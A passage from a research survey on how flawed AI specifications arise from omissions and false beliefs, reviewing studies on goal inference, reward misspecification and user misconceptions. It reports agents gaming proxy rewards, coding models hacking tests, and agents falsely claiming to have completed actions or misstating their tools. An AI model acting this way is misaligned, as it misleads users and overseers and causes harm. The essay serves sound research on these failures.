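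Applied too broadly, this rule would leave almost no failures classified as omissions, because almost anyone who leaves something out could say they assumed the agent would know it. A false belief should therefore count as the source only if it is specific, such as "it has no access to that folder", and the specifier actually relied on it. A vague trust that the agent will be sensible is present in nearly every instruction, so it explains very little.

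In the opposite case, the specifier never had the missing information. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) build a small causal model of the colonial governor who paid for dead cobras. Without a bounty, the snake population is 1 and the governor's utility is −2. He expects a bounty to make people hunt snakes, which would reduce the population to 0 and leave only the cost of the payments, for a utility of −1. In the true model, people also breed snakes, so the population rises to 2 and his utility falls to −5.

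The governor's model gives breeding no effect on the number of snakes. The model would be the same whether he had considered that effect and dismissed it or had never thought of it. Halpern and colleagues suggest that one can read it as unawareness. To classify a failure, it is useful to ask whether the specifier already had the missing information. The governor did not, so he would have had to learn something about the world before he could put it into his offer. His failure therefore counts as a false belief about the world, though this stretches "belief" to include something he may never have considered. The user who forgot to mention the retention rule already knew it, so that failure counts as left-out context.

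### When a failure has several sources

Lawyers use a but-for test to decide whether a defendant's act caused an injury, asking whether the injury would have happened without the act. The source test has the same form and therefore the same weaknesses. Halpern (2015) works through the standard difficulties in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, using the example of a forest in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match.

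In one version, the forest burns only if both things happen, so removing either prevents the fire and both are but-for causes. Specification failures can also have joint causes. Suppose the user in the disk case forgets to mention the retention rule and also thinks that the agent moves files to a recycle bin, when it actually erases them. The records would have been saved if the user had mentioned the rule, or had known about the erasure and therefore asked for a backup first. The source test identifies both the omission and the mistaken belief as causes, so a complete classification lists both.

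In the other version, either the lightning or the match is enough to burn the forest. Removing one changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. Redundant causes are probably common among specification failures, because a user can hold two false beliefs that are each enough to produce the same bad instruction. Suppose the folder contains records and the agent can open it, but the user thinks that it contains only old logs and that the agent has no access. If only one of these beliefs were corrected, the user would give the same instruction and the agent would delete the files, because the user would still think either that there was nothing worth protecting or that the agent couldn't open the folder.

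Halpern's modified definition handles this by allowing a combination of facts to be the cause. Roughly, a set of facts caused an outcome if the facts and the outcome all occurred, changing the whole set would have prevented the outcome, and changing only part of it would not have. When testing a change, one may hold other facts as they actually were but may not alter them. In the forest that needs only one spark, the lightning and the match together are the cause. Similarly, if no single correction prevents a specification failure, an investigator can try pairs, then larger groups, and report the smallest group that prevents it.

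Another difficulty arises when one cause acts before another can. In a well-known example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet her throw is clearly the cause. Halpern solves this by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw.

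Suppose the user remembers the retention rule but leaves it out because they think the agent can't open the folder. Had they known about the access, they would have become distracted while rewriting the instruction and left the rule out anyway. Correcting the false belief would not have saved the files, so the simple source test would not identify it as the source. But distraction played no part in what actually happened, and holding that fact fixed correctly makes the false belief the source. Reaching this answer requires evidence of why the user left out the rule, such as a message saying that the agent couldn't get into the folder anyway. Halpern shows that adding such details about mechanism to a causal model can change what counts as a cause, and he says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one.

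Some researchers also divide responsibility numerically. Chockler and Halpern introduced a measure that divides the number of changes involving a given agent by the total number needed to alter the outcome, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) applies it to teams of agents. Applied to sources instead, the measure gives each joint source a score of 1, since one correction is enough, and each of two redundant sources a score of 1/2. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values, which average the difference that correcting each cause makes over every possible order of correction. This method would give each source 1/2 in both disk examples. These equal scores don't show whether repairing either source alone would prevent the failure, as it would with joint sources but not with redundant ones.

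## False beliefs about the agent

When people state an objective, they predict what the agent will do with it. The user in the disk case thought the agent couldn't open the folder, and their instruction would have been safe if that had been true. People can be wrong about which actions the agent can take, how thoroughly it will search for ways to score, how it will read the objective, or what it has already done.

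The *Expectation Alignment* model does not include false beliefs about the agent's past behaviour, because the specifier states the reward once, before the agent acts. Such beliefs matter when people judge an agent's work and their judgement influences its next objective.

### What the agent can do

People who underestimate an agent leave out prohibitions that seem pointless, while those who overestimate it may ask for something in a way it cannot carry out. The agent then has to work out which parts of the request matter. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Goal Alignment*, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants good tea leaves but doesn't ask for them, and the robot's quickest plan uses some poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The user also suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea, but the robot can't climb ladders.

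The user's false belief about climbing is probably not the source of the bad tea. A user who learned the truth would suggest another way to reach the good leaves, but might still ask only for "tea". Mechergui and Sreedharan do not say whether the user forgot to mention quality, which would count as left-out context, or never considered that the robot might use poor leaves, which would count as a false belief about the agent.

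Their algorithm extracts the goal from the impossible plan. The robot knows how the user imagines it, so it simulates the plan in the user's model and lists everything that would be true at the end, such as "the tea contains good leaves" and "the robot used the ladder". The true goal must be somewhere on this list, since the user believes the plan achieves it. If the robot can make the whole list true by other means, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, and estimates how likely the user is to want a fact f with the formula

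p(f) ∝ exp(−β |C(π) − C(π_f)|)

C counts the steps in a plan, π is the user's plan, and π_f is the shortest plan that, in the user's model, achieves both the stated goal and f. The parameter β sets how strongly the robot expects people to suggest short plans. Suppose the user's plan takes six steps, plain tea would take three, and tea with good leaves would take six. With β = 1, the good leaves get a weight of e⁰ = 1, while a fact that the three-step plan already produces gets e⁻³, or about 0.05. The leaves get more weight because the three extra steps in the user's plan are evidence that the user wants what those steps lead to.

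The order of the questions also depends on which facts the robot can achieve. The robot stops asking when the user insists on something impossible, or when it finds a plan that achieves every fact the user has confirmed and every fact it has not yet asked about. Asking "is that all you want?" would not work, because people don't think to specify obvious facts, such as that tea should contain water.

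Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard problems from planning competitions. They deleted one randomly chosen condition from each goal and gave the simulated user a model in which actions had fewer requirements and fewer side effects than they really did.

| Domain | Facts the robot could ask about | Problems solved without a question | Average questions in the other problems |
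|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3–8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21–26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24–25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 |
| Logistics | 12–13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Rover | 42–69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

Most of the saving comes from the 13 problems in which the robot could produce everything the user expected. It asked about nearly every fact in Blocksworld and in the harder Logistics problems. The experiment tests whether a robot that knows its user's false beliefs can recover a missing condition. Because the missing conditions were random, it can't show whether false beliefs lead people to leave conditions out.

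A robot can also be wrong about which options its user considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

A user's false belief about what an agent can do can lead the agent to infer the wrong objective. Suppose someone thinks a cleaning robot can't lift chairs, so they demonstrate sweeping around them. If the robot assumes they considered lifting the chairs, it will conclude that they want the dust underneath left alone. The robot's assumption is a second false belief, which strictly belongs to the robot or to the designer who supplied its assumptions.

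Freedman and colleagues use a common model of human choice in which a person picks option c from a set C with probability proportional to exp(β · r(c)), where r(c) is the reward the person expects from c. The robot applies Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the choice, but uses the set of options it assumes the person had. The researchers simulated this in four grids containing patches of lava, with 24 cases for each kind of mismatch. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so a negative figure means the wrong assumption happened to help.

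| Class | Robot's assumed options | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some real options missing | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | Extra options included | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing and some extra | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | Extra options included | Only in the robot's set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing and some extra | Only in the robot's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mismatches did no harm. The high mean for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option the robot imagines, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. A user can easily create this situation by overestimating an agent in some ways and underestimating it in others.

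Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous set of assumed options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The benefit they found in A2 is much smaller than its standard deviation of 0.49, and a generous set also produces B2. The better reason to follow their advice is to avoid B3, but this doesn't make the robot safe. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot wrongly assumed that they had also considered one that didn't, which led to a regret of 0.666.

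### How thoroughly the agent searches

A designer may know everything an agent can do and still expect it to choose an ordinary strategy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested how this expectation fails as agents become more capable. They designed nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: traffic control, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a separate "true" reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

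Pan and colleagues label each flaw as misweighting (wrong relative importance), ontological (the wrong quantity for a concept) or scope (too narrow a measurement).

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Class | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
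| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
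| Blood glucose | Rewards low medical risk instead of low cost | Ontological | Yes, but with no sudden shift |

Pan and colleagues call the four sudden drops phase transitions because the agent switched to a different kind of strategy. In the traffic task that rewarded average speed, the agent controlled cars joining a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down.

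Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stops and the other 20 travel at 30, the average is 600/21, or about 28.6. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the passengers in the stopped car never reach their destination.

A proxy is safe for a particular agent if the designer would accept the highest-scoring strategy that agent can find. A stronger agent searches a larger set of strategies, and the designer may not accept the highest-scoring one in that set. A designer who tested the speed reward on a small network could correctly believe that the reward was safe, but that belief can become false when someone switches to a larger network, even though the reward and the road stay the same.

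Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy score about the same. In Riverraid, one proxy gave smooth movement too little weight. This flaw did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell. Greater skill can also help. As their networks grew, the Riverraid agents penalised for shooting flew better, survived longer and earned more of the game's real points, though some found a bug that froze the plane safely at the start.

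Checking that a proxy usually agrees with the true reward would not have caught these failures. In most tasks, the two were positively correlated even in the behaviour of fully trained agents that were exploiting the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad strategies automatically by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they report ranked bad strategies above acceptable ones less than 60% of the time on at least one task, where random guessing would give 50%.

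The researchers built these flaws on purpose, so the experiments show what happens when a designer wrongly trusts an agent not to exploit a proxy, but give little evidence of how often designers do so. The table also mixes failures from different sources. A designer who knew about the political damage from COVID restrictions and didn't include it would have left out context, whatever they believed about the agent.

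Later studies suggest that stronger agents do not always exploit their objectives more. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests to work with, then evaluated them on hidden ones. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but the gap never reached zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but the rate was still 11.9% in a 32-billion-parameter model, even with the better of two rewards and clean data.

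How well honest work scores can explain why these results differ from those of Pan and colleagues. In their traffic task, stopping the cars scores higher than merging well, so an agent that searches better moves away from what the designer wanted. A correct program, by contrast, passes all the visible tests, so agents that can write one have less reason to look for a shortcut than agents that can't. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this with two small language models that had stopped hacking during training and then started again. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to hacking sooner. With easier problems, one of them never returned to it. A designer may therefore be wrong to assume that a strong agent will behave like a weak one, but also wrong to assume that an agent is too weak to cheat, since its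 weakness can give it more reason to.

Hacking can still appear suddenly as model size increases. In one environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found it only above a certain model size, and only in models that could also predict what the grader would accept. Training also matters. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling model that had received extra reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but treats the comparison as suggestive and does not infer any general effect of scale from differences between models.

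Designers can also tie a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. In this game, a reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

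Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions using different settings of the same algorithm, then ranked the functions under each setting by how well the agents did the real task. The rankings barely agreed, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One function scored about 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 5,000 to 20,000 with a factor of 0.99.

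They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. People counted as overfitting if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward they had tried and abandoned did much better than the one they submitted. This criterion is loose, because a much worse result with any one algorithm was enough.

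When an agent fails to learn from an overfitted reward, that is not a specification failure, because the agent hasn't satisfied its objective. More worryingly, 53% of the participants submitted a reward that described the wrong task in at least some layouts, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in those layouts.

### How the agent reads the objective and what it knows

Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study seem to have misjudged how the agent would interpret their reward values. About 83% used the reward to rate how good each situation was. One expert assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both, reasoning that quenching thirst was better than sating hunger.

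These numbers rank the situations reasonably, but a reinforcement learning agent adds up its rewards over time, and the best policy for these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this collects 0.3 on most steps. Leaving for the food is risky. In the hardest layout of this participant's grid, the food is nine steps away, and the chance of getting there without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. An agent that becomes thirsty on the way loses a point per step as it walks back. The real task gives no credit for standing at the water, because the agent is always hungry there.

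The source test suggests telling this designer that the agent adds up its rewards and letting them choose again. That might not be enough, because people can know the rule an agent follows and still fail to work out what it implies. Another participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to stay at the water. Yet the same participant's reward function gives 0.5 for exactly that state, and Booth and colleagues use it as their example of a reward that fails when food and water are far apart.

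Users of language models face a similar problem, though theirs involves no numbers. *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) claims that people have incomplete mental models of how AI can help. Because assistants write fluently, some users assume that assistants can also work out missing goals and resolve ambiguities, and so give them poorly specified problems. Others underestimate what an assistant can do and fall back on generic commands. Researchers in human-computer interaction call this difficulty the gulf of envisioning.

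Overestimating and underestimating a model both change what the user writes. Someone who believes that a model remembers last week's conversation might ask for "the same format as before", and the model may invent one. Someone who thinks a model can only correct grammar will ask for a light edit when they would have preferred a new structure. In the second case, the user gets what they asked for and may never notice a problem.

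Jo and colleagues also give reasons for vague prompts that don't involve beliefs about AI. People prefer quick results to careful planning, find some of what they want hard to put into words, and may not have decided what they want. Correcting their beliefs about the model would not fix the prompt in these cases, so a vague prompt alone is poor evidence of a false belief about the agent.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) offers more direct evidence from a study in which people who had never used AI agents tried them on simple tasks. Participants generally did not know what to expect from a prompt, and formed their ideas of the agent from its results. The researchers call the resulting hesitation "prompt gambling", since participants worried that a prompt would set off excessive or unnecessary work. Some believed they had to give the agent one step at a time, while others wrote very detailed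 prompts to keep it on track. The study had only 9 to 13 people in each group, too few to detect modest differences, and some of the confusion may have worn off with practice.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found, in controlled simulations, that beliefs about an AI's accuracy predicted delegation better than anything else measured. These beliefs also carried over between tasks. For example, a user impressed by a model's emails may let it plan a trip, even if it plans trips badly. These findings show how a false belief can lead someone to delegate the wrong task, but not how it changes the wording of the request.

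*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied users' regret over actions they would not have authorised, even when the output was correct. In the study, 20 students, mostly new to delegating work to agents, used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The researchers point out that users of current agents can't inspect planned actions in advance or set permissions for each one. Mittal and colleagues report that users often feel this regret when an agent goes beyond what they meant to authorise.

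Sometimes the agent itself causes the false belief. Mittal and colleagues found 204 complaints, 3.1% of the failures in the Reddit posts they studied, about agents that misstated their own tools. One agent told its user that it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to their Gmail account. A user who believes this has no reason to forbid it from sending emails.

None of these studies traces how a false belief shapes an instruction and how that instruction leads to a failure. To do that, researchers would have to record what people believe when they write a prompt, correct the false beliefs of some of them, and compare the prompts and results.

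### What the agent has done

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy some files to a new server. The agent skips a folder but reports that it has finished, so the user tells it to delete the originals, which destroys the only copy of that folder. The user was wrong about where the files were only because they were wrong about what the agent had done. This counts as a false belief about the agent rather than the world, because a more reliable agent would have made the belief true.

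Mittal and colleagues collected 679 complaints about agents reporting actions that never happened. These made up 10.3% of all complaints and were among the most common kinds. In one case, an agent said it had updated 15 files but had not properly changed one of them. These complaints don't include false reports that nobody caught. In the researchers' survey, more respondents had experienced the kinds of failure that they found easier to notice. Only 4 of 17 had knowingly encountered an agent that passed a check while missing its point, which may partly be because this is hard to notice.

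Mistakes about past behaviour do more lasting damage in training, where people's ratings become the reward. An evaluator who thinks a robot hand has grasped a ball, when the hand is only in front of the ball, rewards the wrong movement. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If training accounts for the evaluator's belief that the hand grasped the ball, the system can learn that the evaluator values grasping.

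In their model, people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw. Each piece of behaviour ξ contains a feature ω to a true degree λ(ξ, ω), and the evaluator gives the feature a weight R(ω). The true value of the behaviour is

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω)

The evaluator, however, sees an observation o and believes it contains feature ω to degree ε(o, ω). Their rating is therefore Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω). The weights R(ω) are the same in both sums, so a system that knows ε may be able to recover them from the ratings and use them to calculate the true values.

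The following example simplifies one of Lang and Forré's and uses invented numbers. An evaluator gives working code a weight of 3, simplicity a weight of 1 and a security flaw a weight of −5. All four programs work.

| Program | Actual features besides working | What the evaluator notices | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | Simple | 4 |
| 2 | Twice as simple | Twice as simple | 5 |
| 3 | Security flaw | Nothing more | 3 |
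| 4 | Security flaw | Security flaw | −2 |

Suppose the system has only the first three ratings. Programs 1 and 2 show that simplicity is worth 1 point and working code is worth 3. The third program has a security flaw but got the full 3 points for working, so a system that assumes the evaluator saw the flaw will give security flaws a weight of 0. If the system instead accounts for the evaluator having missed the flaw, it will infer nothing about how the evaluator weighs flaws. This is better, but the system still can't rule out that the evaluator likes them.

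The fourth rating lets the second system work out the flaw's weight. The evaluator noticed the flaw and took off 5 points, so the weight must be −5, even though the evaluator is still wrong about program 3. The first system now has two programs with identical features but different ratings, 3 and −2. If it fits the ratings by least squares, it averages them and gives the flaw a weight of −2.5.

Lang and Forré prove that the ratings identify the true values if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the observations. In the example, no such sum can include a security flaw until the evaluator has noticed one. If this condition fails, some change to the feature weights may change the value of some behaviour without changing any rating. Prior knowledge about what people want can sometimes remove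 this ambiguity.

The evaluator therefore doesn't have to be right about everything, but the system must be able to identify when they are wrong. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody could write down a person's beliefs this precisely. They show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the exact model allows. A broader model may leave more ambiguity, but if it leaves none, it still gives the correct values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain enough concepts to express the evaluator's own. The paper is theoretical and does not test this suggestion.

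## False beliefs about the world

*BASIS*, a benchmark of requests that rest on false beliefs, includes the example of a programmer who runs a script, sees the error message ModuleNotFoundError and asks an agent to reinstall the missing package. The package is already on the computer, but the script is running in a different Python environment, and each environment has its own set of packages. If the agent follows the instruction, it repeats the installation and the error comes back.

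The programmer wanted a working script and asked for a reinstallation as a means to that end. The belief that reinstalling would make the script work is false, and like the supervisor's belief about the two switches, it would be false whichever agent did the work. This case passes the source test because a programmer who knew about the other environment would have asked the agent to run the script there.

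An agent can't detect a programmer's false belief from the instruction alone. "Reinstall the package" is a sensible request if the package is missing, and a programmer who wrongly believes it is missing would word the request the same way. To find the mistake, the agent has to inspect the machine or work out what the programmer has seen.

Asking for a working script would have been safer, but people often specify a method because they know something useful about the task or want to limit what the agent touches.

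### How often requests rest on false beliefs

To find out how common such requests are, *BASIS* examined a random sample of 100 conversations from SWE-Chat, a collection of real exchanges between programmers and coding agents. The sample excluded repetitive, templated conversations and those with eight turns or fewer. Annotators with software expertise judged whether the user's instruction was complete and correct. For the 47 instructions that weren't, they also judged why, and what the agent did about it.

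| What the annotators judged | Label | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the instruction | Complete and correct | 53 |
| | Incomplete | 24 |
| | Incorrect | 14 |
| | Both incomplete and incorrect | 9 |
| Cause of the gap | User's limited view of the project | 25 |
| | User's preferences, experience or expertise | 17 |
| | Neither | 5 |
| What the agent did | Followed the instruction literally | 22 |
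| | Asked a question within the user's mistaken framing | 16 |
| | Recognised the gap and acted on it | 9 |

The annotators attributed 42 of the 47 flawed instructions (89.4%) to the user's state of mind. Agents recognised the gap and adapted in 19.1% of the flawed cases.

Roughly a quarter of the instructions in this sample rest on false beliefs, an estimate based on the 23 conversations in which the instruction contained something materially incorrect. The 47% figure is less useful here because the annotators used the label for a limited view of the project both when a user assumed something untrue and when a user left out a requirement. The estimate of a quarter may be too low, since some incomplete instructions may also result from a false belief, like the tourist's silence about landmarks. The share among all coding requests is probably lower than in this sample, because requests that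 an agent fulfils at once rarely lead to nine turns of conversation.

### What agents do with a mistaken premise

Bug reports often contain a false belief about the world, because people like to add their own diagnosis. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes a report about f1_score, a function that measures how well a program assigns labels. Users can ask it to average over only some of the labels, but it was averaging over all of them. The person who reported the bug thought this happened only when the chosen labels included the one in column 0. A coding agent accepted this diagnosis, wrote a special case for label 0 and left the actual bug in place.

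Zhang and colleagues created more cases like this one. They took bugs that at least three of five language models could fix and had another model write a short, professional-sounding but wrong explanation of each. They ran a coding agent on the altered reports, stopped it when it had gathered enough information to act, and had a range of models take the next step from that point. A judge model with access to the correct repair scored each model's step.

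Among the 11 models that completed the evaluation, the share of misled responses ranged from 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 49% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek's reasoning model was misled in only 5% of the cases it could process, but some were too long for it. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring was also imprecise. The judge agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark, and a model misled at one step might still have corrected itself after running the tests.

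The agents in this experiment had an advantage over the one asked to reinstall a package. A bug report describes the unwanted behaviour as well as its supposed cause, so an agent knows the goal and can check the diagnosis against the code. The *BASIS* benchmark is harder in this respect. It contains 390 invented cases: 120 on personal preferences, 100 on software, 100 on education and 70 on cultural knowledge. For each case, a language model made up a false belief that someone with the user's background might plausibly hold, what that user would have observed, and what they would then request.

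In one case, a Western home cook making Chinese hot pot asked for help dissolving sesame paste in a large pot of boiling water. The cook thought the paste was a stock concentrate, like miso or a bouillon cube, but it is a dipping sauce made mostly of oil. InternLM recommended egg yolk or starch to bind the paste to the water. GPT-5 explained what the paste was for and suggested keeping it out of the pot.

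The researchers compared two ways of asking for help. In one, the model received the request and proposed a solution. In the other, it first had to infer the user's beliefs and background, then use them in its solution. A judge model scored each solution against a checklist of facts. The table gives the average score over the four subject areas, where 100 means every solution covered its whole checklist. For the last column, the model also saw ten turns of the user's earlier attempts.

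| Model | Solution only | Belief inferred first | Belief inferred first, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Every model did better on average when it inferred the user's belief first, with gains ranging from 2 to 13 points. More reasoning alone doesn't explain this, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.0 when told only to think step by step, barely more than without that instruction. The content of the belief also mattered. Models generally gave better solutions when the researchers told them what the user actually believed, and worse ones on average when given a belief from a different case.

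The history helped much more than the instruction to infer beliefs. Some of that gain came from information about how the user's attempts turned out, rather than from a better understanding of the user. For example, the report that the paste won't dissolve gives a model information about the paste as well as about the cook.

The user is wrong in all 390 cases, so the experiment doesn't penalize a model for suspecting every request. It also can't measure how often the same instruction would lead a model to second-guess users who are right, and such users wrote more than half of the instructions in the SWE-Chat sample. An agent that questions every request to reinstall a package would annoy many users whose package really is missing.

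A model can also recognise a user's false belief and still adopt it. In another *BASIS* case, a developer's web application connects to its database, but a command-line tool using the same settings fails with a certificate error. The developer thinks the tool looks for the certificate files in the wrong folder and asks for full file paths. In fact, the tool never receives the certificate settings. The small model Qwen3-8B correctly described the developer's theory, then adopted it. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct beliefs and good solutions, a version of the same model described the theory equally well but recommended passing the certificate settings to the tool. The researchers picked these two answers from several runs because the contrast was clear. On average, the training raised solution scores by 3 to 11 points, depending on the subject and the length of the history.

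### Why a clarifying question can fail

In 16 of the 47 flawed SWE-Chat conversations (34%), the agent asked a question but still missed the problem. Suppose the agent asks the programmer which package version to install. The programmer answers honestly, the agent installs that version, and the script still fails. The answer is based on the same false belief as the request, so it makes the wrong instruction more precise.

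Asking the user works well when they have the missing information, such as a retention rule they forgot to mention. Here the missing fact is on the machine, and the programmer doesn't know it. The agent can still ask about the programmer's goal, such as what they were doing when the error appeared. It can also check the environments first and report that the package is already installed in one of them, so the programmer can revise the request. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithms likewise query users only about what they want, which people can answer correctly even if they are wrong about how to get it.

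In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether such questions about goals help language models. They generated 100 problems in each of five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks or directing rovers. The simulated user held two to four false beliefs about the starting situation and had a plan that would work only if those beliefs were true. The researchers also deleted one to five of the user's goals from the robot's instructions. The model had to list all the user's goals, including the deleted ones, and no others.

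In the first experiment, models answered directly, and none wrote a question unprompted. In the second, they wrote questions, and another language model with access to the true goals answered them in place of the user. The table shows the share of problems fully solved using one prompt wording.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
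| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped Gemma a great deal in Blocksworld but made little difference elsewhere, while Qwen did worse in four of the five domains. With a second wording, Gemma improved in every domain and Qwen in three. Each run completed a slightly different set of problems within the time limit, so the small differences may mean nothing.

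The losses occurred partly because models added more goals of their own after asking. With the first wording, the share of Qwen's answers containing a goal the user did not have rose from 11% to 36%. The simulated user was also unreliable. It often simply listed the goals, which made the task easier, but sometimes made false statements.

The models in this study also had information that a real agent would lack. They saw both the true starting facts and the user's version, so they knew what the user was wrong about, and their questions were about the goals. The results therefore don't show whether asking can uncover a false belief. The best score without questions was 52%, so knowing the false belief is not enough to infer the goals. As in the *Goal Alignment* experiment, the researchers deleted goals at random, so the false facts did not cause the omissions.

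### Rewards that treat means as ends

The same confusion of means and ends can occur when a system learns a reward from people's choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), which gives this example, shows that even a small mistake of this kind can be very harmful.

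Their argument depends on the difference between reward and value. The reward of a state is what a person gets from being in it, while its value also includes the reward they can expect later. Standing at the door of a restaurant has little reward but high value for a hungry person. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates the two if it is, up to scale and a constant, a mixture

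(1 − β) r + β V\*

Here r is the true reward, V\* is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures the degree of conflation.

They then construct a task with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an instrumental state with reward −1. From there, the agent can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

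Let ε = 1/100 and M = 100. An agent that always moves on takes an average of 102 steps per round, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is right about the common state and the goal but assigns 5 to the instrumental state. Under the learned reward, moving on earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

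Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They attribute the task's sensitivity to the fact that the agent can visit the most rewarding state only rarely, but can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only as a step towards the goal.

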